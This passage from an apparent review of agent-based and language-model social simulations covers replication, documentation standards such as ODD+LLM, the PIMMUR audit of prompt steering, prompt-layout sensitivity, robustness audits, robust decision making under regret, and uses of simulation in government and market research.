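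Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times for a million generations in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. After 100 generations the norm was almost always established, as Axelrod reported, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once cheating is rare, the few remaining cheats act only when they are unlikely to be seen, so agents who fail to punish them are unlikely to be caught either. More agents then stop punishing cheats, and cheating increases again.

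Changing the payoffs also altered the result. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the payoffs for punishing lenient agents to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from cheating from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost every run, because more frequent cheating gave agents more occasions to punish leniency. They don't blame Axelrod, who lacked the computing power to discover these effects. The short-run result may be the relevant one for some questions, but a generation in the model has no defined length in real time.

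### Writing a model down

To rebuild a model, researchers need a full description of it. Axtell and Axelrod spent about 60 hours between them rebuilding one, and still had to meet to clear up ambiguities in the text. Since 2006 many modellers have used a template called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) to describe the agents and their properties, the order of events, the starting conditions, and the equations or rules behind each behaviour.

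A language-model agent has no such equation. Its behaviour depends on how the program assembles the prompt, how much history it includes, how it turns the reply into an action and what it does with a reply that makes no sense. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reviewed 28 published simulations and found that the papers and their linked materials left such details undetermined in 77% of cases. It proposes adding five sections to ODD to record them.

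To test how much such details matter, they rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly pick one of two letters and score when they match their partner. They changed one design choice at a time and ran each version 20 times. In the baseline, 35% of runs settled on the letter M. In six of the seven variants, such as one that presented an agent's memories in a different format, the share was between 30% and 55%. The seventh variant addressed the language model as a player instead of as an observer predicting what a player would do. All 20 of its runs settled on M, about three times faster.

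The original paper specified the observer version, so this variant represents a careless reading of it. Downes and colleagues also used a different language model, so the original simulation might be less sensitive. The other six variants are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because with 20 runs the 95% confidence interval around the baseline is 18% to 57%. Sizeable differences could therefore have gone unnoticed, as Axtell and colleagues had warned.

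### An audit of 576 simulations

A complete description can still describe an experiment that builds in its own answer. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 language-model simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The name comes from the initials of six criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a violation | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
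| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Agents have only a name and a number of friends | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what others actually do | The prompt tells a single agent that ten peers chose option A | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents carry experience from round to round | Agents in a rumour chain only paraphrase the last message | 16.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't dictate the result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 53.3% |
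| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the study is testing | Agents play a version of Sugarscape, which models know from their training | 62.3% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data | The only comparison is with a mathematical theory | 63.9% |

The shares leave out simulations whose papers lacked the necessary information. Only 14 of the 576 demonstrably met all six criteria.

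For two of the criteria, the audit team used six current language models as judges. Given only a simulation's instructions, the models correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases. They also judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the result. (The table's figures differ slightly because a simulation fails there if at least three of the six models object.)

The steering figure is rough and depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash to 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some models objected to ordinary personality traits that the human judges considered legitimate. The recognition figure has a different weakness, which is that a model that can name an experiment when asked may not act on that knowledge while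 taking part.

The audit team therefore reran five experiments with the flaws removed. One was a study of fake news in which agents met, talked and decided what to believe. The original prompt said that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency". An average of 56.1% of agents believed the false story with that instruction, compared with 32.8% without it. For false scientific claims, removing the instruction reversed the outcome, and nearly all runs ended with every agent disbelieving the story within five rounds.

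Another experiment tested social balance, the theory that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original agents read a list of who liked whom, then stated whether they viewed each other agent positively or negatively. Many cited the theory by name in their reasoning. In the new version, agents had to work out the relationships from a group conversation, their profiles varied, and their prompts no longer revealed the theory. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Adding the conversation without the other two changes made almost no difference. In the new version, an agent that befriended two agents who disliked each other would typically remark on the awkwardness and keep both friends.

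Two of the other results also weakened, while the fifth, about how friendship networks grow, changed little. These reruns are good evidence that the original prompts produced much of the reported results, but they don't show that the corrected agents are more like people. Without the confirmation-bias instruction, for example, agents rejected a story about hurricanes at the equator by reasoning from geography, which many human readers would not do.

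### One persona in three layouts

In the pricing markets, two innocent-looking prompts led to different prices, but their content differed. Ye and colleagues changed little more than the layout. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona was a strategic player trying to maximise its long-term payoff, written as prose, a bullet list or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

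Agents run by GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when their persona was written in prose, but only 23.0% of the time when it was a bullet list. The few words changed in the bullet list are unlikely to explain the difference, because agents cooperated 97% of the time when given a table that repeated the bullets' phrases exactly and added only row labels.

Ye and colleagues define the sensitivity of an outcome $Y$ to a change in design as the absolute difference between its average with and without the change:

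$$S = \left|\,\bar{Y}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{original}}\right|$$

For the switch from prose to bullets, $S$ is 0.752. To find out whether interaction magnifies such differences, the researchers also had single agents play four simple programs: one always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random and one copies its opponent's last move. The average sensitivity against these programs was 0.271. Amplification is the difference between the two figures:

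$$A = S_{\text{pair}} - S_{\text{fixed}} = 0.752 - 0.271 = 0.481$$

A negative $A$ means that interaction dampened the effect. The results for four models were:

| Model | Change from prose | $S_{\text{fixed}}$ | $S_{\text{pair}}$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Bullets | 0.27 | 0.75 | +0.48 |
| | Table | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bullets | 0.32 | 0.78 | +0.46 |
| | Table | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
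| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bullets | 0.07 | 0.36 | +0.29 |
| | Table | 0.07 | 0.36 | +0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Bullets | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| | Table | 0.06 | 0.08 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

A researcher who tested GPT-5.2 agents one at a time would have concluded that the table layout was riskier than the bullets, but when the agents were tested in pairs, the bullets were riskier. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have seen little to worry about.

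The amplification figures may reflect a difference in the prompts as well as the effect of interaction. Single agents learned that their opponent followed an unknown fixed policy, while paired agents learned that the other player was a model "with the same prompt framing". An agent that believes it is playing a copy of itself has an extra reason to cooperate. Rerunning the pairs without that sentence would show how much it contributed.

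In the echo-chamber simulation by Ye and colleagues, the effect of layout was easier to miss. When they rewrote the personas from bullets into prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, in 99.7% of matched decisions, so comparing how often agents posted, replied or reposted would not have revealed a problem. But the agents picked the same person to respond to only 55.1% of the time, and this change made the network less divided by opinion.

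### What an audit would cost

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose that stronger claims should require stronger audits. A researcher who only wants to suggest a possibility should show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. One who claims to have found a mechanism should also vary the agents' design, their memory, the rules of interaction and the environment. Claims about policies need the broadest testing, because readers may take them as predictions.

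The TRAILS checklist has 13 dimensions. Eight concern the simulated system itself, such as the language model, the network or the number of agents, and five concern how the program presents that system to the model. Researchers record the results on an "audit card". They state the claim, decide in advance which changes to test and how much the result may vary, and identify which changes correspond to something in the real world. The claim then gets one of four verdicts: robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive.

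Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own simulations with GPT-5.2. The claim that agents cooperate stably depended on the implementation, because of the bullet list. The claim that echo chambers form was inconclusive, because nobody had defined how divided a network must be to count as an echo chamber.

To estimate roughly the size of a full audit, suppose a researcher tries two alternatives for each dimension except the choice of language model, one at a time. With the baseline, that makes 25 versions. Running each 30 times on four language models takes 3,000 runs, or 6,000 for a policy experiment, because every version has to run with and without the policy. At the one or two dollars per run that Dave and colleagues paid for their benchmark simulation, 6,000 runs would cost $6,000 to $12,000, which many research groups could afford. The million-agent social media simulation took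 a week per run, so 6,000 runs would take about 115 years on the same machines. For an exploratory claim, three prompts on two models with 30 seeds each would take only 180 runs.

Thirty runs may also be too few. The 75-point drop in cooperation had a confidence interval of plus or minus 13 points. If a policy's effect varied as much from run to run, estimating it to within 5 points would take about seven times as many runs.

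Ye and colleagues accept that researchers can't test every design choice and advise starting with those closest to the claim. For a claim about stable cooperation, that means testing the persona and the description of the game before the format of the memories. This is sensible, and memory format did matter less in their experiments. But the advice relies on researchers guessing correctly which choices matter, and few would have guessed that putting memories in a bullet list would change the results when putting them in a table would not.

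Ye and colleagues acknowledge that passing an audit would not make a claim true of people. If every model tested is more agreeable than people are, a result that depends on agreeableness could survive every change on the list.

### When sensitivity is legitimate

Experiments on people are also sensitive to wording, and participants guess what researchers want. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne in which an effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed routines for handling such problems, such as repeating an analysis under every defensible set of choices, and that simulation needs its own.

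A simulation of people should be sensitive to some changes. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 19 points more when the instructions called defection "exploiting" the other person. People might well react to that word too, so Ye and colleagues treat the difference as a condition to state alongside the claim. An experiment with human players could check the size of the effect. It couldn't check the effect of laying out a persona as a bullet list, because that layout corresponds to nothing in real people.

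The PIMMUR criteria can also conflict with a study's purpose, and the audit team allows for this. Telling agents to be selfish breaks the minimal-control rule in a general study of cooperation, but not in a study of how selfish people behave. The team also exempts research on AI agents themselves, where researchers may want to study the agents' tendency to recognise famous experiments.

Unawareness is the hardest criterion to meet. Researchers choose well-known games partly because theory and human data exist for comparison, and models recognise those games most easily. Newer models may recognise experiments more often, since older ones identified only 50.8% in a smaller pilot review. Disguising an experiment can change it. In the social-balance study, the disguise removed the agents' list of relationships, so they had to rely on conversation. The audit team suggests trying models trained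 only on historical texts, which would contain nothing about later experiments, but those texts would also contain nothing about the technologies that a regulator wants to study.

Agents in policy simulations have to know the rules they are under to respond to them, but they don't need to know what the researchers expect to find. Dave and colleagues checked their benchmark simulation against the PIMMUR criteria and kept words such as "gaming" and "exploitability" out of every agent's prompt, though they did not hide the benchmarks from the agents.

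## How governments and companies use the results

Governments have had access to agent-based models for decades but have made limited use of them. The International Public Policy Association called their effect on policy advice and practice "rather modest" in its announcement of a 2019 conference panel. The best-documented cases come from fields older than AI, such as animal disease, water and research funding, and the modellers themselves wrote most of the accounts.

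### A livestock rule and a research budget

After the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, any British farm that took in an animal had to keep its livestock in place for 20 days, a period called a standstill. Farmers found this very hard to work with, but an official inquiry advised keeping the rule until someone had weighed its costs and benefits. *Computational Modelling of Public Policy* (Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues, 2018) describes Silent Spread, the model used to do this. In the model, the size of an outbreak depended much more on how soon the disease was detected than on the length of the standstill. The government cut the standstill to six days, in return for commitments from the livestock industry.

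Silent Spread modelled only the factors that mattered to one decision, because the consultancy Risk Solutions had just a few months and very little data on animal movements. It was not an artificial society. The government later needed a contingency plan for future outbreaks, which raised many more questions, so Risk Solutions built Exodis, an agent-based model in which every agent is a farm. Officials used Exodis during an outbreak in 2007. The claim that the modelling was "critical" to the six-day rule comes from an interested party, since one of Gilbert's co-authors works for Risk Solutions.

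The European Commission used an artificial society when preparing the rules for Horizon 2020, a research programme worth about €77 billion. The model was a version of SKIN (Simulating Knowledge Dynamics in Innovation Networks). Its agents are universities, large firms and small firms, each with its own areas of expertise. When the simulated Commission publishes a call, agents look for partners, starting with those they have worked with before, and submit a joint proposal. The model ranks the proposals by expertise and funds the best. Partners in a funded project learn from each other, which affects what they can offer in later proposals.

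The researchers calibrated the model to the previous programme, then changed one rule at a time and ran each version 15 times. Smaller consortia brought more organisations into the network and allowed the Commission to fund more projects. Adding or removing a research theme made almost no difference to the network. More money per project reduced the flow of knowledge, because it left fewer projects to learn from.

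The model matched some of the data well, producing 207 large projects compared with 209 in reality. It was less accurate on other figures. About half of all simulated proposals won funding, compared with a fifth of real ones. The researchers considered this harmless because they only needed to reproduce the funded projects. But a real university considers its odds when deciding whether to spend months on a proposal, so the model is less convincing as a guide to how many organisations would apply under new rules.

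Gilbert and colleagues write that the results "ultimately informed" Horizon 2020. *Simulating Knowledge in Innovation Networks*, which the University of Surrey submitted to a national assessment of its research, also says there is evidence of influence, and quotes a 2013 Commission document that cites the project. The quoted passage, however, is about how earlier programmes had brought organisations together, and it doesn't connect any rule in Horizon 2020 to a simulated result. The Commission clearly paid for the model and read the findings, but it is much less clear that the rules would have been different without them.

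The two projects also differed in how closely the clients were involved. Farmers, officials and vets helped build and question Silent Spread at every stage. The Commission's staff met the SKIN modellers only at the beginning, middle and end. Some of the staff changed jobs during the project, and by the end the clients had a rather poor understanding of what the model was for. They wanted the modellers to recommend policies, while the modellers thought they should only test policies the clients proposed.

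### Looking for flaws before a rule takes effect

A simulation can also improve a policy that a government has already decided to pursue. When the British government wanted to reform the licences that let businesses take water from English rivers, modellers built an artificial society of all the licence holders in a river basin and linked it to a detailed model of the water. Each day the agents decided how much water to take and could trade their rights, while simulated regulators stepped in if the river ran too low. According to Gilbert and colleagues, the simulation exposed many unexpected and often unwelcome effects, and officials changed the design of the reform. The work also helped officials before the simulation ran, because they had to state the reform precisely enough for someone to program it.

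Testing a new rule in an artificial society requires agents that respond to the rule. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that data gathered under one policy are a poor guide to behaviour under another, because people change what they do when the policy changes. He was criticising statistical models of whole economies, and economists call his argument the Lucas critique. Agent-based models avoid part of the problem by representing decisions directly, but a decision rule calibrated under the old policy can still fail under the new one.

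Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies a similar argument to AI laws that sort systems into risk categories. Companies may split up or rebrand a product to escape a stricter category, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. The argument is theoretical, and Paz proposes testing such laws in simulations first. Suppose a law covers AI systems with more than a million users, and 100 systems qualify. If 30 companies can cheaply split their product in two to get below the threshold, the law will cover only 70 systems, and users of the other 30 will lose its protection.

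A simulation would show companies splitting a product to get around a rule only if its program allowed agents to do so. If it did, learning agents could discover that splitting benefits them. Language-model agents might suggest it unprompted, but the program would still need a way to carry it out. One precaution is to ask lawyers and companies how they would get around a rule, then add those actions to the model.

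### Choosing a policy without a forecast

Often nobody knows which of several models is right. Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished two ways of using models. Researchers usually combine the known facts into a single model and use it as a substitute for the real system. In exploratory modelling, they accept that many details are guesses. Each run shows how the world would behave if one set of guesses were correct, and the researchers learn by comparing many runs.

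RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes, turned this into a method for making decisions. Analysts generate a large and varied set of scenarios, look for a policy that does reasonably well in nearly all of them, then have the computer search for scenarios in which that policy fails. They revise the policy and search again. To compare policies, they use regret, which is the difference between a policy's result and the best result that any available policy would have achieved in the same scenario:

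$$R_m(j,f) = \max_{j'} P_m(j',f) - P_m(j,f)$$

Here $P_m(j,f)$ is the performance of policy $j$ in future $f$, judged by the values $m$. The values matter because customers and sellers, for example, may disagree about which result is best.

In an invented example, a competition authority doesn't know whether pricing software keeps prices high rarely, only when rivals share a supplier, or almost everywhere. The table shows how much each of three policies benefits customers in each scenario, with the regret in brackets. A ban has the same result in every scenario because it removes the software.

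| Policy | Rare collusion | Shared suppliers only | Widespread collusion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave firms alone | 100 (0) | 70 (0) | 0 (60) | 60 |
| Monitor prices | 85 (15) | 65 (5) | 45 (15) | 15 |
| Ban the software | 60 (40) | 60 (10) | 60 (0) | 40 |

Monitoring is close to the best policy in every scenario but is not the best in any of them, so an authority that relied on one forecast would always choose a different policy.

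The analysis can also show how much the choice depends on probabilities. If the authority rules out the middle scenario, monitoring has the highest expected benefit when the probability of widespread collusion is between 25% and 62.5%. Officials who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it falls in that range.

Minimising the largest regret can, however, reverse the choice between two policies when a third is added. Suppose someone proposes a state-run marketplace that would score 100 if collusion were widespread and 30 otherwise. The largest regret then rises to 55 for monitoring but stays at 40 for the ban, so the ban becomes the preferred policy, although neither policy has changed. The RAND book lists other problems, including that the rule can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster and that it counts a view equally whether one person holds it or a thousand do.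 Lempert and his co-authors therefore use regret to guide discussion and report the conditions under which the chosen policy would do badly.

*Reopening California*, a study of ways for the state to lift its COVID-19 restrictions, dealt with extreme scenarios by ranking each strategy by the 75th percentile of its regret, the level that its regret did not exceed in three-quarters of the scenarios. Using other percentiles changed some rankings but not the main conclusion that strategies with a constant level of caution were worse than others.

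Low regret also doesn't guarantee a tolerable outcome, because regret only compares a policy with the alternatives. *Science and policy in extremis*, which examines the scientific advice to the British government in early 2020, concludes that it may have been too much to expect advisers to recommend only actions with acceptable results in every realistic scenario. In many of the scenarios considered at the time, even the strictest suppression was followed by a devastating epidemic once the government lifted it.

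Many robust policies are adaptive, meaning they specify in advance what will happen if circumstances change. The competition authority might begin with monitoring and commit to a ban if margins rose by a certain amount after rival firms adopted the software. Such a plan needs a warning sign that appears early enough to act on. A government may also call its policy adaptive merely to put off a hard choice, a risk acknowledged in the RAND book.

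The number of scenarios is another difficulty. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios* cites an energy study with 441 feasible ways for Europe to become carbon-neutral and another with 1,968 near-optimal designds for a renewable electricity system. Few ministers will read them all, so analysts have to summarise them, for example with decision trees that show which early choices separate one group of designs from another.

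The RAND book argues that a diverse enough set of scenarios will probably include a useful approximation of the real future. This is plausible if the models differ in structure, but ten thousand versions of one model all leave out the same things. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends the method to organisations working on AI policy and reports finding no examples of its use in that field. It also warns that many organisations adapting the same model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas organisations that plan separately tend to fail in different ways.

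### Building the model with the people it describes

In participatory modelling, people affected by a policy help decide what goes into the model, criticise its rules and interpret its results. In Silent Spread, for example, many farmers distrusted models at first because the government had used them in 2001 to justify killing animals on farms next to infected ones. According to Gilbert and colleagues, by the end people who had disagreed bitterly accepted the results, and one expert called the model the "collective brain of the group".

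Participants can supply facts that no dataset contains, and they are more likely to trust a model they have helped to build. But their trust doesn't show that the model is accurate, since a group can agree on a wrong assumption. The British and European cases also don't prove that participation makes a model more influential, because the projects differed in many other ways. For example, a narrow question about one unpopular rule is easier to settle than the design of a research programme.

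Furtado (2023) notes in *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool* that modellers' backgrounds and points of view shape their assumptions. This makes it hard to accept Gilbert and colleagues' claim that policy models are "ethically and politically neutral to build and run", though not necessarily to use. In a model of a benefits office, for instance, someone has to decide how to weigh a payment wrongly refused against one wrongly made. A treasury official and a single parent may weigh these errors very differently, and the policy that performs best in the model may depend on whose weighting the programmer used.

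AI FORA, an international project led by Petra Ahrweiler, one of the researchers behind SKIN, takes a participatory approach to AI that helps officials decide who receives public welfare. Participation is particularly useful here because people disagree about what a fair decision is, and those who depend on welfare rarely have a say in designing the software. Its success depends on what agencies do afterwards. If an agency has already bought a system, a workshop in which claimants explain what is wrong with it does little for them.

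Models are sometimes used only to prompt discussion, which they can improve without affecting any decision if the participants have no power to make one. In Ethiopia, officials and experts used SWAP, a model of how farmers decide whether to protect their soil, to raise basic questions that specialists tend not to ask each other. They said that it helped their discussions, but that they had little freedom to change how they worked and that people further down the hierarchy needed such tools more.

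### Simulated customers for sale

Companies such as Simile and Aaru sell simulated respondents, which clients can question before or instead of surveying real customers. Simile grew out of research by Park and colleagues on agents built from interviews. Simulated respondents appeal to clients because they are fast and cheap. A client can try dozens of slogans or product ideas in an afternoon.

Claims about accuracy need more care. A vendor might report a correlation of 0.9 between its simulated customers' average answers and those in a real survey. This may only show that the model can predict which questions people tend to answer positively, such as whether they like saving money. That would not help a client choose between two prices for a new product. Predictions about prices need particular caution because Park and colleagues' agents did poorly in games with real money.

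Success stories are weak evidence too. If 20 clients each ask which of two advertisements will sell more, a vendor that guesses at random will be right about ten times and can publish those ten cases. A client can get better evidence by asking for the vendor's full record of predictions, including the failures, or by running its own test. It could write down the simulation's prediction, show each advertisement to a separate, randomly chosen group of customers and compare sales. Companies can run such tests more easily than governments, because they may have the answer within a week and can repeat the test with every campaign.

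The stakes also differ for companies and governments. A company that picks the wrong slogan loses some sales. A city that asks simulated residents about a new surveillance system may save the cost of a consultation, but real residents could have raised a problem that nobody had thought of, rejected the question, or organised against the plan. Simulated residents also tend to underrepresent unusual views, so the people with the strongest objections may be missing. Gilbert and colleagues similarly warn that large datasets can leave out small but important minorities while appearing to cover everyone.

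Accurate simulations would bring a different danger, because the method a health service could use to find the clearest explanation of a vaccine could also help a fraudster or a political campaign find the most effective lie. Language models tend to exaggerate effects, but that would not prevent this misuse, since the simulation only has to rank the messages correctly. Testing on simulated people also leaves fewer traces than testing on real ones, who might complain or talk to a journalist.

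### Forecasts that change the outcome

When a government publishes a forecast, people may react to it. Suppose that 900 patients will need hospital care next month if nobody publishes anything, and that for every 10 patients in a published forecast, people become cautious enough to prevent 5 cases. If the published forecast is $F$, the actual number will be

$$N = 900 - 0.5F$$

A forecast of 900 patients would lead to only 450, and critics would say the modellers had exaggerated. Only a forecast of 600 would come true. To find that number, the modellers have to know how strongly people react to the forecast, which is usually the hardest thing to measure.

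Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. If a respected simulation predicted that most AI developers would skip safety tests, a developer might expect its rivals to skip them and do the same. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent did, though nobody has tested whether a forecast would have the same effect. Modellers can examine this risk by adding agents who read the forecast, and they can publish projected outcomes under several policies instead of a single prediction.

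Gilbert and colleagues observe that numbers and charts look more certain than they are, so readers lose track of which parts are data and which are assumptions. Clients may even press modellers to play down the uncertainty. The 60% uptake figure for contact-tracing apps spread without the assumptions behind it. The Silent Spread team showed officials how much risk would remain under each option, which is more useful for a decision than a single estimate of outbreak size.

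Outside checks could help but are uncommon. Furtado cites a warning that by the time a model reaches policymakers, probably no third party has tested it, and often only a handful of people can run it. Models also go out of date. Of the policy models that Gilbert and colleagues described in 2018, only Exodis was still being maintained. A government that wants to reuse a model has to pay for its upkeep, and may be unable to publish the model for others to check if the data are confidential.

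### Trying a policy on real people

Gilbert and colleagues argue that when a policy is risky and its setting is complex, it would be unethical not to model it first. They see simulation as a middle way between a laboratory experiment and introducing the policy. Pilot schemes test only one or two versions of a policy, and they may unfairly give a benefit to one group and withhold it from another. But pilots show how actual people respond, which no simulation can do.

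China has promoted real-world "AI social experiments", in which researchers study how people and institutions change as AI comes into use. Researchers could find that teachers stop setting certain kinds of homework, even if nobody had thought to include homework in a model. They will find it harder to work out what would have happened without the AI. If the richest schools adopt it first, comparing them with other schools will be misleading unless researchers choose at random which schools get the AI or adjust for the difference in wealth.

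Simulations can help researchers decide what a trial should measure. TELL ME, a European project, built a model of how people respond to official messages during a flu epidemic. The modellers expected to find data linking the messages to behaviour, but the available figures covered only whole populations. To fill that gap, a health service would have to record which message each person received and whether they then got vaccinated.
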